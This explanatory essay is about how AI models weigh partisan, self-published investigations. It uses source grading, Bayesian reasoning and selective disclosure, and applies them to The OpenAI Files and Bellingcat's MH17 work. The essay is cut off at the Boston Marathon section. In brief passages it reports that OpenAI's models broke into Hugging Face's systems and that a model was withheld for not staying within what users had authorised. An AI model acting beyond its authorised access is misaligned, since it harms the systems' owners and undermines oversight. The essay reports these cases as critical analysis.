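# How AI models should weigh self-published investigative advocacy of mixed reliability

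## What these documents are and how to weigh a claim in one

Investigative advocacy is a published investigation whose author also campaigns, litigates or invests on the basis of its conclusion. The genre includes activists' dossiers on companies, campaign groups' reports, amateur investigations of crimes and wars, and research by short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) on the firms they bet against. Much of it is self-published, meaning the author or the author's organisation issued it and no independent editor could reject it. It can still be right, and campaigners sometimes find records that newspapers and regulators missed, partly because they have a motive to keep looking. That motive also tempts them to claim more than they found. A typical document mixes authentic records with guesses about what lay behind them, and its title claims more than either.

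Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may be trained on such a document. A search tool may also retrieve it when somebody asks a question, and the model may then have to write an answer about the accusation in it. Accepting the whole document spreads unproven accusations, sometimes against named people, while rejecting all of it discards records that may be hard to find elsewhere. Researchers have not yet tested models on activist dossiers as a class, so evidence on how to do better has to come from similar cases. The more basic question, for people and machines alike, is how much a careful reader should believe any one claim in such a document.

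### One dossier, four layers

Suppose a woman in a small river town is suing the local chemical plant and publishes a forty-page dossier on her own website. She reproduces permit records showing 24 breaches of the plant's discharge limit, the maximum amount of a given chemical it may release into the river. She infers that managers hid the breaches from the town. She writes in the title that the plant "poisoned a town".

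The permit records are the first layer. A record is a document, image or figure that a third party can check without trusting the author, and anyone who doubts these can ask the permit office for its own copies. The claim that managers hid the breaches is an inference, a conclusion about motive, knowledge or cause that the author draws from the records. It doesn't appear in any permit record. The title is part of the framing, which is the wording, order and emphasis that shape what readers take the records and inferences to mean. The title's phrase "poisoned a town" literally means that the chemical reached people in a dose that harmed them, and a breached discharge limit doesn't establish that.

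Selection is the choice of which true records to show and which to leave out. It is harder to check than the other layers. Nobody can find it by reading the dossier more closely, because the evidence is in files the author didn't print.

The layers are harder to separate than this suggests. If the permit office marked the 24 readings as breaches, the count is a record. If the author compared raw readings with a limit she had looked up elsewhere, the count includes an inference, though one that's easy to check. Separating the layers still matters because one can be wrong while another is right. If the managers hid nothing, the 24 breaches would remain, and a single verdict on the whole dossier would be wrong about one of those claims.

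### Grading the source and the claim separately

Intelligence services have long faced a similar problem because informants also have interests. They commonly use the Admiralty system, a two-part grade that dates from British naval intelligence around the Second World War. The version in NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* uses a letter for the source's reliability, from A (completely reliable) through B (usually reliable), C (fairly reliable) and D (not usually reliable) to E (unreliable). It uses a number for the information's credibility, from 1 (completely credible) through 2 (probably true), 3 (possibly true) and 4 (doubtful) to 5 (improbable). Analysts use F when they cannot judge the source and 6 when they cannot judge the information. A probably true report from a usually reliable source gets a B2.

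The letter stands for source reliability, or how often a source has been right, and the number stands for claim credibility, or how well a particular claim is supported. NATO instructs analysts to judge each without letting the other influence it.

The woman in the river town gets an F rather than an E because she has never published anything before and so has no track record, good or bad. Her claims get different numbers, so the grades within her one document can range from F1 to F6. The claim of 24 breaches might start at 2 and improve to 1 once somebody has compared her copies with the permit office's. The concealment claim is closer to a 4, for reasons the arithmetic below makes clearer. The poisoning claim gets a 6 until somebody produces data on exposure or illness.

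People find it hard to keep the two ratings separate. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) reports a test of 37 US Army captains who were close to finishing an intelligence course. Only about a quarter of them treated the two scales as independent. The rest assumed that a good letter would come with a good number. The paper also describes an earlier Army field exercise in which 87% of graded reports had a matched pair such as A1, B2 or C3, and 74% were graded B2. When the two parts of a grade nearly always match, the second adds little information.

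Samet suggested replacing the pair of grades with one number, the probability that the report is true given everything known, including the source's record. That's sensible when somebody has to act. Earlier on, though, a bare "25%" doesn't show whether the next step is to check a document or to find another witness. It seems better to keep the grades separate while collecting evidence and combine them at the end.

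Language models can make the captains' mistake as well. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) gives examples from Llama, a Meta model that was asked to rate the credibility of websites. In one, Llama rated a think tank's site low, citing its clear ideological bias, while the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check had rated it high. Llama's reason was poor whichever rating was right. An author's ideology suggests which way the author's errors will lean and what the author will leave out, but it's weak evidence of how often the author's facts are false. In another example, Llama rated a site low because it could find no information about it, which amounts to reporting an F as an E. The rating service had also rated that site low, so the two ratings agreed even though Llama's reason was bad. The researchers chose these single outputs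 as illustrations, so they don't establish how often models reason this way.

### How far one dossier should move a reader

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine the evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence doesn't help decide whether the claim is true, however striking it looks.

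Suppose that managers deliberately conceal breaches at one in ten plants with this many, which gives a prior probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that the dossier's main support for inferring that managers hid the breaches here is that the plant's newsletter to residents never mentioned one. If managers were hiding the breaches, the newsletter would very likely omit them, say with a probability of 90%. If they weren't, the probability might still be 30%, since few companies volunteer bad news in a newsletter. The likelihood ratio is therefore 90/30, or 3. Multiplying the prior odds by 3 gives 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, which is a probability of 25%.

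That calculation did not count the author's own conviction as evidence. She is suing the plant and would probably have accused its managers whether or not they were at fault, so her accusation alone has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Her interest in the outcome should reduce the weight of claims that rest on her word, but not the weight of the newsletter or the permit records.

Suppose next that a former shift supervisor, who has never seen the dossier and has no part in the lawsuit, tells a reporter that managers ordered staff not to discuss the readings outside the plant. Some firms routinely give such orders, so this account isn't proof, but suppose it is five times as likely if managers were hiding the breaches as if they weren't. The odds of 1 to 3 become 5 to 3, and the probability rises to about 63%.

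Two blogs then repost the dossier. How much should that add? When evidence arrives in sequence, the ratio for each new item has to take the earlier items as given. So the question is how much more probable the reposts are, *given that the dossier exists*, if the managers hid the breaches than if they didn't. The bloggers copied without checking and would have copied a false accusation just as readily. The ratio is 1, and without the supervisor's account the probability stays at 25%. A reader who counts each repost as a fresh piece of evidence with a ratio of 3 gets a very different result:

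1/3 × 3 × 3 = 3

Odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 75%. On NATO's scale of verbal probabilities for analysts, 25% is "unlikely" and 75% is "likely". Two acts of copying have raised the probability of the accusation more than the supervisor did.

The supervisor's account counts as independent corroboration because the supervisor did not get the claim from the first source. NATO uses the term circular reporting for apparent corroboration that traces back to one source, and warns that it can arise when many intermediate units retransmit that source's report. The older Army scale that Samet studied was very vulnerable to this because it defined its top grade for information as "confirmed by other sources". Samet asked what an analyst should do when a few sources confirm each other by repeating something highly improbable. Repetition can mislead language models in much the same way, because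 they may count three pages that repeat one claim as three sources.

Real cases often fall between the supervisor and the bloggers. A newspaper may repeat the accusation after its reporters and lawyers have reviewed the file, and its report deserves a ratio somewhat above 1. Corroboration also supports only the particular claims that were checked. If a blogger visits the permit office and confirms all 24 breaches, the record becomes nearly certain, but the probability that the inference about the managers is correct hardly changes.

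None of these inputs is precise. With a prior of 3% instead of 10%, the same newsletter evidence gives a probability of about 8%; with a prior of 30%, it gives about 56%. Reasonable people could defend any of these priors, and the captains Samet asked to turn grades into probabilities gave widely different answers. The calculation is still worth doing because readers have to state what the evidence would look like if the accusation were false, and they can spot double counting that they would miss if they relied on a general impression.

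### How true records mislead

So far the arithmetic has used only what the author chose to show. Suppose the permit required one sample a day for two years, so that 706 of the 730 samples were within the limit. Suppose also that 21 of the 24 breaches fell in one three-week stretch while a pump was out of order, and that the plant's manager wrote to the town council about it in the first week. The author has the letter and leaves it out. Every record in her dossier is genuine, and a fact-checker would find nothing to correct. But if such a letter is five times as probable when managers are hiding nothing as when they are hiding something, its likelihood ratio is 1/5. Including it takes the odds from 1 to 3 down to 1 to 15, a probability of about 6%, which is lower than before anyone opened the dossier.

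Economists call this situation a disclosure or persuasion game, in which an interested party holds evidence that it can withhold but cannot forge, and somebody else has to decide what to believe. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model has the lowest lifetime cost. The chart may be accurate, but the buyer still has a problem because the salesman chose it.

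The theory's best-known result is encouraging. As *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) explains, a receiver who assumes the worst about anything the sender conceals can make concealment unprofitable. Suppose readers took silence as a sign of average evidence. Everyone with better than average evidence would then show it. That would lower the average among those still silent, so the best of them would have a reason to show their evidence too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only those with the worst evidence stay silent.

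By this argument, a sceptical reader can recover much of what the dossier's author left out. A reader who knows that the permit required 730 samples, that the author has them all, and that she wants the plant to look bad should assume that every sample she didn't show was clean. That gives the correct breach rate, 24 in 730 or 3.3%, even though the source is partisan and no opponent has answered it. The same reasoning applies to the letter. If the council's correspondence is open to the public, the author could have strengthened her case by showing that it contained no warning. Because she printed nothing from the file, the reader has reason to suspect that it does contain one.

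*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985; published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 1986) examines when a decision maker can depend on information from people with a stake in the decision. The conventional wisdom was that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about both the relevant variables and what the parties want. If the decision maker lacks that sophistication or knowledge, competition is not generally enough. The most useful exception here is a contest between parties whose interests are sufficiently opposed. Each then has a motive to supply what the other left out, so the decision maker needs less knowledge and sophistication. In other settings, the decision maker needs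 both competition between the parties and scepticism about what they say.

Readers' scepticism is the weaker safeguard against omissions in dossiers. Most people don't know how many samples a discharge permit requires, so they can't tell what is missing. Nor can they always tell whether the author had the missing results, since the permit office may have sent her only the breach notices. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) lists several conditions for full unravelling, including that disclosure costs nothing and that the receiver knows the sender has the information. Without that knowledge, the receiver can't rule out that the sender is silent because she doesn't have the information. Even where the conditions hold, many people don't reason as the theory requires. In Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), volunteers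 played a simple sender-receiver game. Senders showed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers weren't suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes.

That leaves the rival, in this case the plant, which has every reason to produce the council letter. This is the best argument for looking up what the accused party has published in reply. A flat denial from the company deserves about as much weight as the author's flat accusation, but documents attached to the denial may deserve a lot. Rivals can also have reasons to omit the same thing. If the company once paid the author's group to settle an earlier complaint, neither side may want to mention it. Lambert (2006), in *The Market for News*, reports a similar argument by the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, that on some subjects a person could watch both liberal and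 conservative news and still miss some of the facts, because neither audience wanted to hear them.

### Where developers and models decide

What can be weighed in an AI system depends on when the weighing happens, and the earliest point is the choice of training data. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in web pages, books and code. Each error slightly adjusts the millions or billions of numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Afterwards the model has no copy of the dossier to look up. It may retain little more than an association between the plant's name and the word "poisoned", with no reliable trace of who made the connection or why.

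Developers decide what goes into the training data with the help of quality filters, which are rules or classifiers that sort millions of documents. They then have each document's text, web address and usually its date, but not the user's question or any later rebuttal, and they don't have time to call the permit office. They can compare documents across the whole collection, though, so this is a good stage to catch the two reposts, at least if the bloggers didn't reword them.

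The choice at this stage is also crude: keep the document, drop it, or give it more or less weight. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022), a paper in disclosure theory, studies receivers who can take only a limited number of actions, and cites earlier findings that such receivers may not get the sender to reveal everything they know. The sender has no reason to be a little more candid if that wouldn't change the receiver's decision. If a filter only keeps or drops pages, an author whose dossier is already good enough to keep gains nothing by printing the council letter.

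Retrieval comes later, when a system fetches documents in response to a question and places them in the model's input. Most chatbots that search the web work this way. A search system ranks pages against the question and passes the top few to the model, often as extracts. The model then has the question, the current date, the identity of each site and possibly the company's reply and the permit office's own files. But it may receive the passage accusing the managers without the page on which the author mentions her lawsuit, and the dossier and its reposts may take up three of the top results.

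Human reviewers have a good sense of what a search system should fetch instead. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) lists 77 comments, some in Icelandic, that reviewers made on web sources they had flagged. They objected to partisan sources and opinion pieces, and several asked for the primary source. One wrote that a certain politician was respected but cited no sources, so a better source could be found. That reviewer graded the claim separately from the person, as the Admiralty system requires. For the invented dossier, a search system following the same approach would go to the permit office.

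The last decision comes when the model writes its answer. It has the question, the fetched passages and what it learned in pretraining, and it can make much finer distinctions than a filter can. It can report the 24 breaches as documented in the permit record and add that the dossier contains no health data. It can also attribute claims and mention the source's interest where that matters, presenting the alleged concealment as an inference by a resident who is suing the plant. The model cannot weigh a letter that was never fetched, but it can work out which records a case like this would normally leave, notice that the council's correspondence is missing, and search again before it answers.

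## The OpenAI Files: an activist dossier examined claim by claim

The river-town dossier was invented, so its layers were easy to separate. *The OpenAI Files* is a real dossier, published as a website about OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Two American campaign groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, launched it on 18 June 2025. Since then, OpenAI has finished the restructuring that the groups opposed, and former executives have testified under oath in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and the company, which Musk co-founded and now competes with.

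### The publishers and their sources

Field reports in *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works* that Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, spent about a year collecting public information on OpenAI and a month turning it into a report. The site has more than 50 pages and 10,000 words, and draws on corporate disclosures, legal complaints, open letters and press reports. Nolan (2025) points out in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that much of the material had already appeared in the press. So the publishers mostly selected and framed existing material. They also added a few inferences, including a chart of OpenAI's corporate structure and a list of Altman's investments, both of which Field describes as their best guess.

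The OpenAI Files is openly a work of investigative advocacy, although Johnston told Field that it was an archival project and that readers could draw their own conclusions. His description is hard to square with the home page, where the publishers call the restructuring "the final unmasking of a company that can no longer sustain its founding myth". They also list the reforms they want. The Tech Oversight Project's press release, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), calls for OpenAI to keep its limits on investors' profits and for lawmakers to treat the company more warily. The Midas Project lists countering "corporate propaganda" among its activities.

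The publishers state that they had complete editorial independence and took no funding or help from Musk, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft or any other competitor of OpenAI. This addresses the most obvious worry, but the statement doesn't name the actual funders or cover the interests of the people the site quotes. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), left for Anthropic. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, have since started their own AI companies. That is a reason for some caution about claims that rest on their word, though not about any documents they point to.

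The press release gives the number of sources as over 200, but that doesn't show how many are independent of each other. Of the eight citations on the home page, two lead to OpenAI's own statements, one to a post by Leike on X, and the other five to four press articles, in Vox, *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Atlantic*. Two of the most damaging quotations come from Murati, who said she wasn't comfortable about Altman leading the company to AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most human work), and Sutskever, who said Altman shouldn't have "the finger on the button". The publishers present them as separate voices from inside the company, each with a name and job title, but Nolan traces both quotations to one *Atlantic* article by the journalist Karen Hao. They are still two people's opinions, but readers are relying on Hao's reporting that either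 person said it.

OpenAI declined to comment to Field and didn't respond to Nolan, so a reader looking for the other side has to go back to the original stories, where the company and its defenders replied.

### Profit caps and control of the company

The publishers' best-supported claim is that OpenAI once capped its investors' profits at up to 100 times their investment, with the rest going to its nonprofit parent, and was planning to remove the caps. Anyone could check this in OpenAI's own announcements. Not For Private Gain, an open-letter campaign against the restructuring, compared the safeguards before and after OpenAI revised its plan in May 2025 and listed the caps as explicitly gone. The prediction proved right when OpenAI completed the restructuring that October, which Perlo and Wu (2025) reported for NBC News.

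The publishers' framing, that OpenAI was trading its legal obligation to humanity for unlimited investor returns, is more debatable. An investor with the full 100x cap who put in $1 billion would have had to make $100 billion before the nonprofit received anything from the cap, so the caps mattered only if OpenAI succeeded on an extraordinary scale. In the final deal the nonprofit got a stake worth about $130 billion, slightly less than Microsoft's, according to SFF's *Challenging OpenAI restructure as for-profit company*, a round-up by a foundation that helped lead the opposition. No document can settle whether the public lost by the exchange, because that depends on how likely such success is.

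The OpenAI Files also has a small problem of selection. Under "Then", it quotes OpenAI's 2019 promise to put its mission ahead of returns. Under "Now", it quotes a December 2024 statement about becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that has to balance profit against a public purpose. Six weeks before the site went up, OpenAI had dropped part of that plan and said the nonprofit would keep control. The quoted sentence was still accurate, and the page mentions the reversal elsewhere, but a search tool that extracted only the two quotations would miss it.

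A second claim about that reversal is that OpenAI was presenting itself as preserving nonprofit control while "potentially disempowering the nonprofit". The publishers are inferring how a legal structure will work in practice. Bret Taylor, who chairs the nonprofit's board, had written that the nonprofit would continue to oversee and control the company. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* quotes his statement, then raises the question of what "control" would mean. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said she would check that the nonprofit kept "appropriate control", according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025). She and her Californian counterpart later approved the deal.

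Their approval is evidence against the claim, but it can't show how the board will use its powers. Not For Private Gain (2026) argued in September that the nonprofit might not be supervising the company independently enough. Its main example was an incident OpenAI disclosed in July, in which the company's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These critics are also campaigners, and such a failure could happen even under an attentive board. The claim is still unresolved, so the qualifier "potentially" was justified.

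In the NBC story, Perlo and Wu's phrase "complex ownership web" links to the restructuring page of *The OpenAI Files*. The link may only be a pointer for curious readers, but a reader or a search system could easily take it as NBC's confirmation of the publishers' chart, which is still a best guess.

### Exit agreements and safety

The publishers also claim that OpenAI pressured departing employees into agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The home page cites only one article for this, in which a Vox journalist describes having seen the agreement. One article can be enough when the reporter has read the document, and Fortune (2024) later reported a former employee's confirmation. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* now promises no retaliation and has a section on reporting concerns outside the company, but that doesn't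 contradict a claim about what OpenAI used to do.

What Altman knew is harder to establish. According to the journalist Dmitriy Filonov's Russian summary of the site's main findings, translated into English in *The OpenAI Files*, the publishers contrast Altman's statement that he hadn't known about the practice with documents he signed that let the company take equity back. His signature is on record, but that he read the clause and remembered it is an inference, since chief executives sign plenty of documents they haven't read closely. The signature makes his denial somewhat less likely to be true. An email in which he discussed the clause would be much stronger evidence.

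A heading on the home page drops the attribution from another accusation. In June 2024 *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI insiders were blowing the whistle on "what they say is a culture of recklessness and secrecy". The publishers reproduce that sentence, but their own heading above it, "A Culture of Recklessness and Secrecy", omits "what they say is" and so presents the allegation as fact.

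The newspaper story was based on an open letter from eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signers offered few details. In the disclosure games of the last section, silence is suspicious because speaking carries no penalty. These signers said that confidentiality agreements were stopping them from speaking, so their vagueness is only weak evidence that they had nothing to report, though it leaves outsiders with little to check.

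In the press release, Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, made the much stronger accusation that Altman had "refused to invest in product safety". The best related evidence concerns OpenAI's broken pledge to give 20% of its computing power to a team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, summarised an interview in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the team, said that the company broke the pledge. Meyer (2024), in *Sam Altman’s reputation gets dragged further into the mud*, also reported that the team never got the resources it was promised. Insiders later told *The New Yorker* that the real share was 1% to 2%. Leike wrote as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

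If those accounts are right, OpenAI gave safety far less computing power than it had promised, which is a serious charge but a different one from refusing to invest. More recent events make Haworth's wording look worse. Parks (2026) reported in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* that OpenAI withheld a new Astra model in September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised. OpenAI had to spend something on safety tests to find that out. Still, a decision in 2026 is limited evidence about the company's priorities in 2025, and it doesn't make up for the missing computing power.

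### Conflicts of interest

Altman had said that he had no financial interest in OpenAI. According to Filonov's summary, the publishers answered that much of his fortune was in companies that benefit from OpenAI's growth. Field lists holdings that include Reddit, Stripe, the nuclear fusion company Helion Energy and the longevity company Retro Biosciences, all of which had partnerships, supply arrangements or possible deals with OpenAI. *The Wall Street Journal* had covered his outside investments a year earlier. OneTrust's *OpenAI* (2024), a note on the *Journal*'s article, adds that Altman had chosen to hold no equity in the company and took a salary of $65,000. So his statement could be true of OpenAI's shares and still omit most of what a reader would want to know.

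The investments show that Altman could gain from OpenAI's deals. The press release's list of findings refers only to board members with "potential conflicts of interest", but a few paragraphs earlier Haworth says that Altman "engaged in self-dealing". Self-dealing means using a position of trust to arrange a transaction for one's own benefit. Showing it would require the history of a particular deal, including who proposed it, who approved it and whether Altman stepped aside. According to Filonov, the publishers point out that OpenAI had not announced that any director would stay out of the vote on restructuring. But a company may record such a decision only in its board minutes. The lack of an announcement is probably almost as likely if directors stepped aside as if they didn't, so it is weak evidence that they took part.

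A more specific example comes from the journalist Keach Hagey's account of Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of that account, reports that directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. Altman said he didn't benefit from it. A third party can check who owned the fund, but whether Altman gained from it is disputed, and calling the arrangement "self-dealing" assumes that he did.

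### "Repeatedly lied to board members"

Haworth's most serious accusation is that Altman "repeatedly lied to board members". According to Filonov's summary, the site makes the same accusation and gives two examples. In one, Altman said that lawyers had approved an exception to the company's safety process when they hadn't. In the other, he falsely said that one director wanted another removed.

The first example resembles an episode that Murati described in a video deposition shown at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. According to AI Directory, she testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal team had decided a new model didn't need review by the deployment safety board. Asked whether he had told the truth, she said no. TokenFeed adds that she checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's general counsel, and made sure the model went through the review anyway. Both are minor websites retelling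 the same deposition, so they count as one source.

Murati's testimony strengthens the claim that Altman said something false about the review, but it doesn't support the claim that he said it to a director. Murati was an executive, and the deployment safety board is an internal review panel that is easy to confuse with the board of directors. If the publishers had this episode in mind, they described the statement correctly but misidentified who heard it.

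In an example from Hagey's account that fits the accusation better, Altman told directors that three changes to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had been approved when only one had. Fortune reported that Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, publicly accused him in 2024 of a pattern of dishonesty. Sutskever, also a director at the time of the dismissal, had written a 52-page memo alleging a "consistent pattern of lying", according to *OpenAI*, a post by thezvi about Sutskever's deposition in the Musk case.

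Murati, Toner and Sutskever all had direct knowledge of Altman's conduct and gave sworn depositions in the Musk case, but Hagey describes them documenting his behaviour together before the dismissal. Each may have been persuaded partly by what the others had collected, so treating their accounts as independent and multiplying three likelihood ratios would overstate the evidence. Murati and Sutskever also signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return, though they may have done so to save the company rather than because they had changed their minds about him.

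The main reply came from a review that OpenAI's board commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale. The firm examined 30,000 documents and blamed the dismissal on a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the previous board, Fortune (2024) reported that March. The review concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", according to Heath in The Verge. Taylor said that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman were the right leaders for the company. None of these statements addresses whether Altman told directors the truth. Outsiders also can't check the review's reasoning, because WilmerHale issued no written report, according to Techzine's account of an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation. Six people involved in the review told the magazine that the review seemed designed to limit transparency.

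The evidence supports saying that several former colleagues, some of them under oath, have accused Altman of telling them or the board things that were untrue. "Lied" adds that he knew they were untrue, which is an inference about his state of mind. The trial doesn't settle what he knew, because Musk was suing over whether OpenAI had abandoned its original mission, and Murati's deposition is one witness's evidence in that dispute rather than a court's finding about what Altman said to directors in 2023. Stating that Altman lied without attributing the accusation to the witnesses also creates a risk of defamation.

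The site's account of Altman's earlier career shows how much wording alone can change a reader's impression. According to Filonov's summary, Altman was forced out of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. Gizmodo reports that Y Combinator's leaders have said they didn't fire him and only asked him to choose between their firm and OpenAI. Both versions could describe the same conversation.

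### What a single label would have got wrong

Other writers soon retold the site's claims, and some made its evidence sound stronger than it was. The Decoder's *New platform calls for more transparency in OpenAI's AI development* described the site as a compilation of "internal documents", although Johnston had worked from public information. A leak would have been new evidence, but most of the site repeated stories that were already public. The Blaze wrote that Murati, Sutskever and others "all confirm" serious mistreatment by Altman, which treats accusations as corroboration. Republic World's *OpenAI Files Reveal Power Struggles, Investor Pressure, and Broken Promises* (2025) asked ChatGPT to explain the site and published the reply. The reply named the two groups near the top, then restated some of their claims without attribution. This is a single output, but it is an example of a model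 handling this dossier.

Credibility ratings can drift in the same way. Longterm Wiki rates Nolan's article 3 out of 5, or "good", because it was published in Fortune. The summary beneath that rating repeats the error about internal documents. Fortune's general standards couldn't have revealed the error, because Nolan didn't make it.

If a developer had labelled *The OpenAI Files* "unreliable" in June 2025 and excluded it, the developer would have lost an accurate warning about the profit caps, a sound account of the exit agreements and an index to the original reporting. If the developer had labelled it "reliable", a model might have repeated as fact that OpenAI had a culture of recklessness, or that Altman misled directors about a legal opinion, though he seems to have described that opinion to Murati. On the Admiralty scale, the claim about the caps deserves a 1 and the claim of self-dealing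 a 6, because nobody can judge the self-dealing claim without the history of a deal.

Labelling the website would not have covered the two phrases with the least support either, Haworth's "self-dealing" and "refused to invest in product safety". Both appear in the press release, which the Tech Oversight Project published on a different site.

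## Two citizen investigations: flight MH17 and the Boston Marathon bombing

Many of the disputed claims in *The OpenAI Files* were about what one man knew, which public documents rarely settle. Volunteers have had more success working out where things were. On 17 July 2014, a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Bellingcat, an investigative website that the British blogger Eliot Higgins had launched that week, used public photographs and social media posts to trace the missile launcher to a Russian army brigade. A Dutch court and two international bodies have since ruled on the case. Fifteen months before the crash, users of the discussion site Reddit had tried to identify the Boston Marathon bombers from public photographs and accused innocent people.

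Neither group had an outside editor who could stop it from publishing, and on the Admiralty scale both would have started with an F. Wikipedia's editors now rate Bellingcat as generally reliable, but readers in 2014 didn't have that rating. Bellingcat argued openly that Russia was responsible, and its critics treat it as a party to the dispute, though it isn't a campaign group in the way the Midas Project is.

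### Following the launcher

The weapon was a Buk, a Soviet-designed system that fires anti-aircraft missiles from a tracked vehicle. For Bellingcat's *Origin of the Separatists Buk* (November 2014), six volunteers collected pictures of a Buk that local people, a French magazine and Ukraine's interior ministry had published. They mapped six sightings from Donetsk east to Snizhne and then north to Luhansk, all in territory held by pro-Russian separatists.

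They located each picture by geolocation, matching buildings, roads and other landmarks to a known spot on a map. They estimated some of the times from shadows, which show the sun's position. The shadows in a photograph from Snizhne indicated a time of about 1:30 p.m., and Associated Press reporters had separately described seeing a launcher parked in the town three hours before the crash, or about 1:20. The two methods could easily have disagreed, so their agreement is some evidence that the timing is right.

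The tweets that Bellingcat cites as further support are much better evidence for the launcher's route than for its timetable. Local people posted about the launcher in Torez from 12:07 p.m., but a post about it in Donetsk, where the journey began, is timed at 12:32. If those were the times of the sightings, the launcher reached Torez before it left Donetsk. The simplest explanation is that some people posted well after they saw it, since a tweet's timestamp shows only the latest time the sighting could have happened.

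Bellingcat also tested the Russian defence ministry's claim that the Luhansk video, which shows the launcher missing at least one missile, was filmed in a town under Ukrainian control. The ministry's evidence was an address on a roadside billboard. Bellingcat found the spot in Luhansk and published a resident's photograph of the billboard next to the ministry's version of the text. It told readers that it couldn't establish when the video was filmed.

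Bellingcat next set out to identify the vehicle. It found 16 videos of a convoy driving from Kursk towards the Ukrainian border in late June, and linked the convoy to Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade through soldiers' photographs, which showed the same number plates and unit numbers. One launcher appeared in eight of the videos. The middle digit of its number had worn off, so the volunteers called it 3x2. They flattened the photograph from Donetsk, laid it over a side view of 3x2 and found white markings in the same positions. Then they traced the damage along the side skirt, the panel above the tracks, and used its outline as an identifying mark.

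A match like this is strong evidence only if other launchers don't match equally well. Bellingcat showed that one launcher had kept much the same outline over almost seven months, then compared the Donetsk vehicle with four other numbered launchers, one of them Ukrainian. None fitted as closely as 3x2, but one part of its outline differed. The volunteers reasoned that a dent sticking outwards would look different from an angle, and they found such a dent in two of the Russian videos. That's a good explanation, but their claim that the difference "further confirms" the match is too strong, because they devised the test after seeing the problem.

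Another weakness is that the fingerprint may have changed over time. One of the launchers that Bellingcat didn't pick carried the number 332 in a photograph from 2010. Bellingcat later concluded that the worn digit was a 3, and UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, reproduced Bellingcat's picture of launcher 332 in Russia in 2012. If the number stayed with the same vehicle, four years of damage had changed the skirt enough to hide a true match.

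Archiving was the least developed part of the work. A tweet giving the time of one video had already disappeared, and so had the profile of a soldier whose pictures helped to identify the convoy. Bellingcat had saved screenshots, but its footnotes link to the live posts instead of archived copies, so readers have to trust the screenshots once the posts are gone.

The report acknowledges several gaps. For instance, Bellingcat couldn't show that a missile loader filmed near the border on 20 July had been supporting 3x2. The summary is more confident, citing "undeniable evidence" that separatists controlled a Buk and "strong evidence" that the Russian military supplied it. Neither claim means that this launcher hit MH17. Higgins told the Kyiv Post that Russia's responsibility would be clear if official investigators confirmed the weapon and a launch site at Snizhne. A year later, Bellingcat's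 *MH17* (2015) drew the open-source work together without that condition. Kyiv Post's *MH17 downed by Russia-brought Buk surface-to-air missile* quotes its conclusion that the launcher fired the missile that hit the plane.

### What investigators and judges confirmed

Police and prosecutors from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine formed a Joint Investigation Team, or JIT. In May 2018, after comparing the images itself, the JIT announced that the launcher had come from the 53rd Brigade. On 17 November 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in absentia of murder and acquitted a fourth.

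The court's reasoning supports most of the route Bellingcat mapped for the missile launcher. The District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022) lists pictures from every town on Bellingcat's map, among others. Experts had checked where and when the pictures were taken and whether they had been tampered with. The judges found that separatists brought the launcher from Russia overnight, that its crew fired from a field near Pervomaiskyi, a few kilometres south of Snizhne, and that the separatists then sent it back.

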